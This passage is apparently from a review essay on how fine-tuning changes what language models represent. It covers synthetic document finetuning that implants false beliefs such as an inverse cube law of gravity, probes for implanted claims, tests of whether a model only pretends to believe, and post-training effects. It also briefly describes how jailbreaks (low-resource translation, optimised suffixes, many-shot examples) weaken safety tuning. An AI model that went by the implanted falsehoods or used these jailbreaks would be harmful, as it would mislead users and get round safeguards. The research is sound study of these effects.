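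| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. In the first, Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to convince the tested model of the claim. The researchers kept the most effective prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, the layer-editing method that shields other stored facts from an edit. AlphaEdit can only link a subject to a new object, so the researchers had to split each description into many one-sentence edits.

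### From a hot cake to a maintenance budget

One of the false claims is that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of 350 °F (about 175 °C). A model that has only memorised the number will repeat it when asked for the temperature, so Slocum and colleagues used three tests of generality to check whether the model also applied the claim in other contexts. They gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim, for example by asking about heat safety in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that break an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess.

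Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The question doesn't mention cakes or temperatures, but the implanted claim affects the answer because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To use made-up numbers, suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost $20,000 each. If each oven lasts ten years, the bakery must set aside $20,000 a year for replacements. If higher temperatures shorten that to eight years, the figure rises to $25,000. To reach the higher figure, a model has to combine the implanted claim with what it already knows about ovens.

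A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out unclear answers. SDF and prompting both led models to use the false claims in indirect reasoning, though SDF was less reliable on practical tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, much as older editing methods had on ripple effects. Some implanted claims affected answers on distant topics, as when a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training documents were all in English.

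Much of this depended on how varied the documents were. One experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced the number of different instructions for writing them, until the documents were only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on paraphrases still gave the false answer to direct questions, but did much worse on the indirect tests. This is probably because a model can predict a paraphrase by remembering a sentence, but has to apply the claim in different settings to predict a repair manual, a recipe and a safety leaflet.

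### Arguing with the model

Challenging the model distinguished SDF from prompting, but the generality tests didn't, because a model that follows instructions in its prompt also applies them consistently.

One test stated in the system prompt that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the implanted Kansas result still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the model that had only been prompted with this result answered that the amendment had failed. Across the 24 claims, the instruction lowered the rate of false answers only slightly for the SDF models but substantially for the prompted models.

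Slocum and colleagues also had Claude argue against the claim for four rounds. The SDF models usually held their position and often tried to convince Claude with details from the invented world. When asked to find errors in a text containing the claim, they typically missed it unless the claim was among the least plausible.

The implant was only partly successful in the gravity model. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, this inconsistency makes the implanted law a poor candidate for a belief. The model could still use the correct law in some contexts, so training on 40,000 documents had not erased it.

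Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and varied the length of that reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. In one case it wrote that the common advice for cakes is 350 °F but still concluded that 450 °F was best.

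That is weaker evidence of firm belief than it looks. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning claims they treat as settled. A model may hold on to a false claim because it rarely checks such claims, even if it has enough knowledge to find the mistake. Future training could make these checks more common.

Contrary evidence from an apparently authoritative source had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a description of the real world, the SDF models often gave up the false claim. But the original model also often accepted the false claim when the same search tool returned the false description. Both results could come from a general tendency to defer to documents in the prompt, so the first is weak evidence of how deeply training had implanted the claim.

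### Could the model be pretending?

To see whether a model could pass tests of belief by only playing along, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions, so high scores on those tests are not good evidence of belief. Its score fell sharply when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the SDF models mostly kept to the claim.

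They then set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. Developers train assistant models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a false claim should answer correctly in these situations. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the SDF models gave the false answer much more often than the pretending model did. This makes pretence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some models may keep pretending even when somebody might get hurt.

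In another experiment, the researchers added a notice to every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even when it listed exactly what was false. The models could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but this didn't stop training from implanting the claims.

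However, instructing the model to pretend during training prevented implantation. The researchers trained the model on conversations with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the system prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the weight changes had affected how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

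This result bears on claim C, that fine-tuning changes only the output distribution. Both kinds of training make false statements more probable, but one changes what the model says in ordinary conversation, while the other changes what it says under a particular instruction. The effect of training therefore depends on both the false statements in the training text and the model's existing distinction between asserting something and acting a part.

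### What truth probes detect

Fine-tuning might teach a model to say that cakes bake at 450 °F while its activations still represent the statement as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with two kinds of probe.

Researchers trained the standard probe on an edited model's activations for true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted claim. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) succeeded for most claims; the main exceptions were the most egregious ones.

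That counts against the strong form of claim C, because the training changed the model's internal representations as well as its words. The implanted falsehood now lies on the "true" side of a direction that also separates ordinary truths from falsehoods. As with any probe, though, the result doesn't show that this change causes the model's new answers.

Prompting produced the same reversal, which makes the result harder to interpret. The prompted models had their original weights and often dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. The probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, even if the model would abandon it under pressure. If so, SDF could have succeeded on this test even if it implanted the claim fairly shallowly.

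The second, adversarial probe is stricter because it searches for any direction that can still separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Without the true implants, the probe could do well just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

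This probe classified most of the implanted false claims as false. It missed all the SDF-implanted events set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. By this measure, the model represented the missed claims in the same way as real knowledge.

The two groups of events aren't equally good evidence for claim B. For events after the cutoff, the model had no earlier knowledge to overwrite, and it often treated the false version as plausible before fine-tuning, so implanting these claims is closer to adding new information. The three earlier events are better evidence that fine-tuning can replace existing knowledge, but there are only three. The probe was also linear and used only one layer, so a trace of the original facts could remain in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

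Even when the probe did catch an implanted claim, the model did not necessarily disbelieve it, because a difference in representation is not the same as disbelief. Somebody may remember learning one capital city at school and another from a quiz show and be equally sure of both. Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial probe down into simpler features. Some responded to hypothetical scenarios, which fits the idea that the model treats an implanted claim as a supposition. Others responded to how normal a text seemed, which may reflect only the style of the synthetic documents. These used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe could have picked up a trace of that.

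For egregious claims, the test results mostly indicate that the implant is shallow, since the models could often criticise the claims and the probes could detect them. Subtle claims are harder to classify because the models defended them in argument, yet the adversarial probe could still distinguish them from real knowledge.

### What makes a claim hard to implant?

To measure plausibility, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF later worked across the 24 claims (an r² of nearly 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

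The amount of training also matters. Models generally came to believe the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious claims kept increasing up to 40,000. When the researchers kept the number of training steps constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked just as well for the more plausible claims but worse for egregious ones. For one egregious claim, the model gave false answers to 80% of open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but to 50% after training on 2,000 repeated documents.

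Plausibility therefore limits what a given amount of training can do, though more training may raise that limit. A developer who trained a new model entirely on texts from a world with an inverse cube law could presumably go much further than one who adds 20 million tokens to an existing model. But the strong form of claim B holds that fine-tuning can make any claim behave like knowledge from pretraining. SDF did this for a false election result but not for a false law of gravity, even though it got the model to use the law in calculations, so the values it can set are not arbitrary.

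One explanation is that gravity is connected to more of the facts the model has learned. An inverse cube law conflicts with the orbits of planets, the paths of satellites and thousands of worked exam problems, while a false result for one vote in Kansas conflicts with much less. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited facts about popular subjects. Alternatively, repetition may matter more than the number of connections, because pretraining texts state the correct law of gravity far more often than they report that vote. The plausibility measure can't separate these explanations, since both would make the original model assign the false law a low probability.

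In either case, the resistance comes from earlier training and not directly from the facts. A model pretrained on text that says gravity follows an inverse cube law would resist Newton's law just as strongly. Resistance is therefore weak evidence that a model's beliefs are accurate. In practice, it still tends to keep basic beliefs accurate, because most of what people write about gravity, geography or arithmetic is correct.

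The apparent authority of the documents had much less influence. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no strong effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted beliefs somewhat on some tests. The documents worked best when they were consistent with the false description and supported it clearly and directly.

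Larger models held the implanted claims as strongly as smaller ones, or more strongly, across several model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. Training models on a detailed account of SDF beforehand didn't stop them from adopting the claims. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Claims the model never trained on

SDF needs a new training run for each set of false claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever claim a developer wrote in a marked slot in its system prompt. They put each training document after a system prompt whose slot contained the claim assumed in the document. To test the model, they filled the slot with claims not used in training.

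One such claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model might then be asked how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits. It succeeded only if it acted on the claim and never cited the slot as its source, even in its written reasoning.

On simple questions about new claims, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training with 100 false claims and 86% after training with 10,000. On some indirect questions, the trained model did almost as well as separate models trained on each claim with ordinary SDF. The ordinary SDF models did better under repeated challenge, though, and egregious claims remained difficult.

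Claims about events after the model's training cutoff are the easiest to implant with SDF, but unexpectedly they were among the hardest here. The model's training data didn't cover these events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the system prompt instead of presenting them as prior knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes more likely in the final output, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim. Training a model on a false claim with ordinary SDF made them much less prominent for that claim, but they still appeared for other false claims. In the new model, the lens gave similar results for a false claim in the slot and a true one.

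The results for ordinary SDF support the earlier probe results, using a different measure and model. In the other results, fine-tuning had taught the model to treat whatever was in the slot as known. It can't have implanted the claims one by one, because the weights contained no information about the specific claims tested. Training can therefore make a model act on a false claim by changing which text it relies on, without changing what it has stored about the subject.

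Whether this amounts to belief is doubtful, especially in larger models. With 1,000 or more training claims, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new ones, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without naming the slot. Sutradhar and Roger reduced such references in smaller models by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without citing it. They point out that this may only have taught the models not to mention the slot.

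### Damage to other knowledge

Successfully implanting a false belief can change more than that belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones was real, and compared the average probability of the answer "real" for the two groups. The fictional examples included Hogwarts, which the models know from books, and the Ondari River, which the researchers made up for the test. Models trained on a single false claim with ordinary SDF lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, while the model trained with the slot kept most of it.

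The documents may have caused this by presenting invented people, institutions and studies as real. A model trained on 40,000 such documents might learn the intended claim and also become more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general. Standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning showed no comparable decline, so a developer who relied on them would have missed this one.

Sutradhar and Roger also cite reports that SDF can degrade models in ways unrelated to the implanted claim. One is *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that regularly uses SDF and has adapted the standard recipe. Such side effects are a second kind of limit for claim B, because a developer may be able to set a chosen value without being able to keep the rest of the model unchanged.

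### Does being misled show a lack of connection to the world?

SDF might seem to support claim A, that a model's knowledge is disconnected from the world. If a few thousand invented articles can change a model's beliefs about what happened in Kansas, those beliefs seem not to depend on what actually happened there.

The same reasoning would apply to people. If a woman in Peru read about the Kansas vote only in a newspaper that falsely reported that the amendment had passed, she would believe it had. The newspaper could just as easily have convinced her of the opposite. Her belief would still be about Kansas, because otherwise she couldn't be wrong about the vote there. Most of what anybody knows about distant places and past events comes from other people, so nearly everyone can be misled in this way. People can therefore know things about the world even though false testimony can mislead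 them.

This argument removes a reason to accept claim A but doesn't refute the claim. Harnad could still object that the woman, unlike the model, has grounded some words through her senses. SDF doesn't show whether his view or one of the other theories of representation is correct.

SDF also differs from testimony. A sensible reader would stop trusting a newspaper that printed "this story is false" at the top of every page, but similar notices hardly affected the plausible implants. Readers also care who is making a claim, but changing the documents' apparent sources made little difference to the models. Training changes the weights whether or not the model would judge the document reliable if asked, so in this respect SDF is more like repeated exposure than persuasion.

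But the models learned a false claim more readily when it fit what they had already learned. People are also more likely to believe a surprising report if it fits what they already know. The woman in Peru might accept an invented election result but reject a story that Kansas had floated away.

The comparison fails if somebody controls everything the model learns, as Descartes' demon would. A model pretrained only on fiction about an invented planet could hardly be said to know about Earth, however coherent its internal states were. But SDF depends on what the model has already learned from real text. The documents about the Kansas vote use the real state and its real politics. The model could infer a higher maintenance budget from baking cakes at 450 °F only because it had already learned, correctly, that heat wears out ovens.

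## Does post-training change what a model represents, or how it answers?

Developers rarely fine-tune a model to believe falsehoods. They mostly use fine-tuning to turn base models into assistants, in several stages known together as post-training. If claim C, that fine-tuning changes only the output distribution, is true of any kind of fine-tuning, it should be true of post-training, because developers want the assistant to be helpful and careful and don't need it to have new factual beliefs.

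Several developers publish both a base model and the assistant trained from it, so researchers can compare the two to check whether post-training changed the model's internal representations or only how it uses them to answer.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to answer in. Lin and colleagues supported it the same year with evidence that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can get much of an assistant's behaviour out of a base model. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the base model must already have had the abilities behind that behaviour.

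In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning put a thin wrapper around the abilities from pretraining. The wrapper usually occupied a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning easily removed it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes a model less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text were still there after training, but the model had learned offsets, spread across the network, that bypassed them.

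Both results fit claim C, but they cover only artificial tasks and a single behaviour. The hypothesis is also narrower than the claim, which covers everything a model represents and not just its knowledge. An assistant could have learned no new facts in post-training and still represent a request for bomb-making instructions differently from its base model.

### Facts and truth before and after

For factual knowledge, the best direct comparison comes from Du and colleagues, who studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used patching experiments to map how strongly the activation at each layer and token affects a model's true-or-false answer. They compared each base model's map with those of its assistant version and of a version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

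In the Llama family, the maps correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish–English translations. The maps matched just as closely on the one set that came from the fine-tuning data, so the similarity is not limited to facts that post-training never mentions.

The correlations slightly overstate how similar the models are. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the correlations mainly reflect whether the strongest effects occur in the same places. Even where the locations match, the models may represent different content there.

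Du and colleagues therefore also patched activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, so its later layers can still use the base model's representation of a fact. Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones.

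The failures may only mean that the assistant represents the same fact in a form that the base model's layers can't use, much as a rotated activation carries the same information in different numbers. In that case, claim C could still be true.

The truth direction was also very similar in the base model and the assistant, and researchers could use the base model's direction to steer the assistant's judgements. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed more, and the base model's version had only a limited effect in the assistant.

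### Who wrote this text?

Questions about simple facts are a poor test of the readout, because models usually answer them well both before and after post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) instead uses a question that models answer badly, which is whether a person or an AI wrote a given text. The researcher knows the right answer, and the model is given the whole text, so it doesn't need to recall any facts.

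The texts were in German. They comprised 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students had written 61 of the chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model can have memorised those. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions received the same prompt, which asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Each text's score was

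log P(KI) − log P(Mensch)

averaged over both orders of the two options.

Many models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so the share of right answers would reveal little. Laubrock used signal detection theory instead, which separates a judge's sensitivity from any bias towards one answer. Suppose that the scores of AI texts and of human texts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centres of the two curves are d′ apart. If we draw one text of each kind, the difference between their scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AI text therefore gets the higher score with probability

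AUC = Φ(d′/√2), which gives d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At chance, d′ is 0. A d′ of 1 means that the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs. A d′ of −1 means that it does so in only 24%, so the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Bias can't make d′ negative, because it raises or lowers all the scores together.

Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. But the models' own answers were often near or below chance. For instance, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training.

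Six models and three sets of texts gave 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The final version did worse in 14 of them. On average, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from ranking the AI text higher in 50% of pairs, which is chance, to about 40%.

The decline holds on average but not in every comparison. Laubrock repeated the test with two other prompts, and the mean over all three was similar, at −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every prompt. The information is also shallow, since a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the probes. The models were therefore failing to use ordinary features of style.

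Laubrock tested whether the assistants did poorly only because they relied on the wrong features to identify AI text. He put up to 16 labelled examples in the prompt, and most models improved, whether or not they had been post-trained, so the wrong features were part of the problem. But the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five pairs he compared, so the examples didn't undo the effect of post-training.

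Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others that 80% did. By Bayes' rule, this difference should raise the log-odds of "KI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' scores moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models' scores moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. This is partly because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

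For three of the base models, the developers also published versions from intermediate stages of post-training. On the textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. The later preference and reinforcement-learning stages changed it very little.

### The opposite result for negated statements

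Laubrock also asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Post-training mostly helped on this question. The highest possible d′ for this set of statements is 4.54.

| Negated statements (d′) | Probe, base model | Probe, final model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
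| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In every base model, a probe could perfectly separate true negated statements from false ones. Four of these models still judged the statements poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models, because their base versions rarely answered "True" or "False". Qwen3 already judged the statements well before post-training, and OLMo 3 became somewhat worse after it.

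Post-training mostly changed little for affirmative statements about a wide range of facts. The base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, so the models represented little information that their answers didn't already use. Post-training made a large difference where the model represented more than its answers reflected.

Laubrock trained a different probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, it ranked true and false backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of "not", which suggests what the base models were doing wrong. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way reached 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus, so the direction learned from plain statements now also separated true from false among negated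 ones.

This looks like a change in what the models represent, which the probes in the table didn't show because their scores were at the maximum throughout. But all of these probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is already forming its answer, so they may only be detecting that the answers have improved. Researchers have to intervene at other positions to separate the representation of the statement from the readout.

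### Why the readout is not the last layer

Laubrock first looked for the depth at which the changes occurred, using model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. This works for a base model and its fine-tuned version because both started from the same weights, so their layers remain compatible.

In Apertus, the lower layers determined how well a hybrid of the base and fine-tuned models judged authorship on the textbook summaries, so post-training changed more than the last steps of the computation. A hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. The reverse hybrid, with its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the other 24 from the base model, had a d′ of −0.50. In OLMo 2, the difference between the base and fine-tuned models built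 up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated statements, it lay mainly in layers 9 to 16.

A few of these hybrids scored outside the range of their two source models, so the results call for some caution. For example, the Apertus hybrid scored −0.50, much worse than either source model; the fine-tuned one scored −0.04. On the chat messages, early layers from the base models removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned models were not enough to reproduce it.

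Early layers can be part of the readout because the model starts using its representation of a text before it has finished computing it. In the authorship prompt, the question comes after the text, and attention carries information from the text to the question in every layer. Information that reaches the question's tokens in layer 5 can affect the answer as much as anything the last layer does. The readout therefore happens at the tokens after the text, through most of the network's depth.

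Patching supports this account for authorship. At layer 16, halfway through the network, Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned Apertus model's activations for the text with those from the base model, and its d′ hardly changed, from −0.04 to −0.11. Replacing the activations for the question and the answer cue instead raised its d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. The activations for the text had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2, but in the lower layers of Apertus they accounted for between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models.

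Negated statements gave a very different result in OLMo 2. Laubrock replaced only the base model's layer-12 activations for the words of the statement with those from the fine-tuned model. This transferred 82% of the improvement. When he moved the question to the end of the prompt, so that the model processed the statement before the task appeared, the same swap still transferred 75%. In the other models he tested, it transferred at most 45% (Gemma 3 12B), 23% (Apertus) and 19% (Gemma 3 4B).

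So in OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated statement, and this change alone improved the answers of an unchanged readout. The strong form of claim C, that fine-tuning never does this, is therefore false.

The change is modest, though. The base model already had the information, because a probe at the end of the prompt could read whether each negated statement was true. Fine-tuning put this information into a form that the existing readout could use. It didn't replace one fact about the world with another, which is what training on false documents aims to do and what claim B requires.

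### Two thousand labels

The fine-tuning data may explain why the same training can improve one judgement and harm another. Laubrock searched the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found more than 2,000 requests in each to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Perhaps fine-tuning improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the task and otherwise alters it as a side effect.

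He tested the first half of this idea by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model himself. Each run used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. In most runs he added roughly 2,000 questions about German news articles, and only these differed between the conditions.

| Added questions | New articles from the same source (d′) | Local newspaper segments (d′) | Textbook summaries (d′) | Chat messages (d′) |
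|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal articles labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question about the topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

After training on correct labels, a model that could barely judge authorship became very good at it on news articles. It also became much better on textbook summaries, which are a different genre and come from a different AI model. But it did worse than chance on chat messages.

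Some features that mark AI writing in news articles mark human writing in chat messages. A probe that Laubrock trained on the original base model to recognise AI-written news also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores for individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Training on correct labels had apparently led the model to base its answers on features it already represented, even where those features were misleading.

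The representation of the texts themselves barely changed. With one small exception, probes worked equally well on the text's activations before and after fine-tuning. But at the end of the prompt, probes trained on one model often did much worse on the other.

This is the clearest demonstration that a little fine-tuning can redirect a readout. It doesn't establish what went wrong in OLMo 2's real post-training, because the run without added questions didn't reproduce the decline. That run used about 2% of the original conversations and trained only low-rank corrections, whereas the developers trained all the weights on the full set.

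A change of readout can be small in this sense and still matter a great deal to users. If an assistant represents a fact correctly but its readout is wrong, users get a wrong answer, just as they would if the assistant had never learned the fact.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

If post-training mostly changes which representations a model uses to answer, the ones it stops using might stay in the network indefinitely. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracks them over very long fine-tuning runs.

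Their main experiment used an artificial language in which a hidden tree generates each sequence of 16 symbols. A symbol at the top expands into a pair, each member of that pair expands into another pair, and so on for four levels. Every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms. The researchers trained a small transformer on this language and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. They tracked how often the model still produced the omitted expansions, and whether it still represented them the same way as their remaining synonyms.

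The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions almost entirely, but when they appeared in its input, it still treated them as synonyms and used them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update to the weights. With the training method they used, each update moves a weight by roughly η. If the updates keep pushing in the same direction, the weight has moved by about ηt after t steps. If their direction is random, the pushes partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a weight by a distance D is therefore

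t ≈ D/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random noise

If a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth, a change caused by a steady push takes 10 times as long, and one caused by noise takes 100 times as long. The time suppression took varied with the learning rate as expected for a steady push, while the time it took to lose representations varied as expected for noise.

To test whether continued suppression caused the representations to decay, Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights towards their original values during training delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the suppression.

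Claim C was therefore roughly true of this model early in fine-tuning and false later. But the later change doesn't support claim B, because accumulated noise can destroy a representation but can't set it to a value a developer chooses.

Even in the early stage, the network changed more than its last layer. When the researchers ran a simplified version whose internal features could not adapt, only the rules at the lowest level of the tree changed as fast as in the full network. The higher-level rules took longer, so the full network must have been adapting some of its features while its representation of the synonyms stayed the same.

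The length of the early stage varies enormously. In the artificial language, the researchers continued fine-tuning for up to ten times as many steps as in pretraining. They also trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English only. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Its representation of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps, a thousandth of the 100,000 used in pretraining. Until then, the model could relearn French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French.

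A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning is too short to damage representations it doesn't use. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use particular formatting styles, and found a similar separation in only some cases.

### Large changes and important ones

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether researchers can find the effects of fine-tuning by looking for the activations that changed most. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, to classify sentiment, answer questions about a passage or translate.

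They measured the change in each layer in several ways, including how far its attention patterns had shifted. To estimate which connections between components matter for a task, they compared a normal input x with a corrupted version x′, in which a mask hides the important words. A connection's score is approximately

| average of ∇L · ( a(x) − a(x′) ) |

where a is the activation that the connection feeds into and ∇L measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that activation. The highest-scoring 400 connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the model's performance.

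The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This helps reconcile the common view that fine-tuning mainly affects the last layers with Laubrock's finding that early and middle layers account for the change in some judgements. The largest changes can be near the output even if smaller changes in earlier layers determine the answer.

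But the scores measure which components the fine-tuned model relies on, and it may have relied on many of them before fine-tuning too. A component can be essential for translation without having changed at all, so the mismatch doesn't show that the large late changes have no effect. Because of the mismatch, though, a measure of change alone, such as the similarity of activations before and after training, can't settle claim C.

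In the same experiments, fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on another, and more so when the two relied on the same components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during training, the model kept part of the performance it would otherwise have lost. So some of the harm came from changes to those components.

### Fine-tuning's share of a single answer

A model's post-training may also affect some answers much more than others. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a way to measure this for a single prompt. In every layer, they split what the fine-tuned model adds to its activations into two parts:

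x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + B_ℓ(x_ℓ) + D_ℓ(x_ℓ)

B_ℓ(x_ℓ) is what the base model's layer would have added to the same activation, and D_ℓ(x_ℓ) is the difference that fine-tuning makes. They add up each part over all layers at the last token, which gives the vectors B and D, and define the tuning contribution as

TuCo = ‖D‖ / ( ‖B‖ + ‖D‖ )

If B has length 9 and D has length 1, TuCo is 0.1. The split is exact for any fine-tuned transformer whose layers add their results in this way.

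TuCo was lower for ordinary web text than for chat requests, as one would expect. Nuti and colleagues also tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a harmful request, on seven open models: translating the request into a language with little training data, adding an automatically optimised string of text, and putting many examples of harmful answers before the request. All three lowered TuCo, and it was lower for successful attacks than for failed ones. In Llama 13B, TuCo predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUC of 0.87.

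These results suggest that the base model's tendency to comply is still in the network and that a jailbreak works partly by weakening what fine-tuning added, which is consistent with fast suppression. Changing the size of D also changed the model's behaviour. For example, increasing D by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

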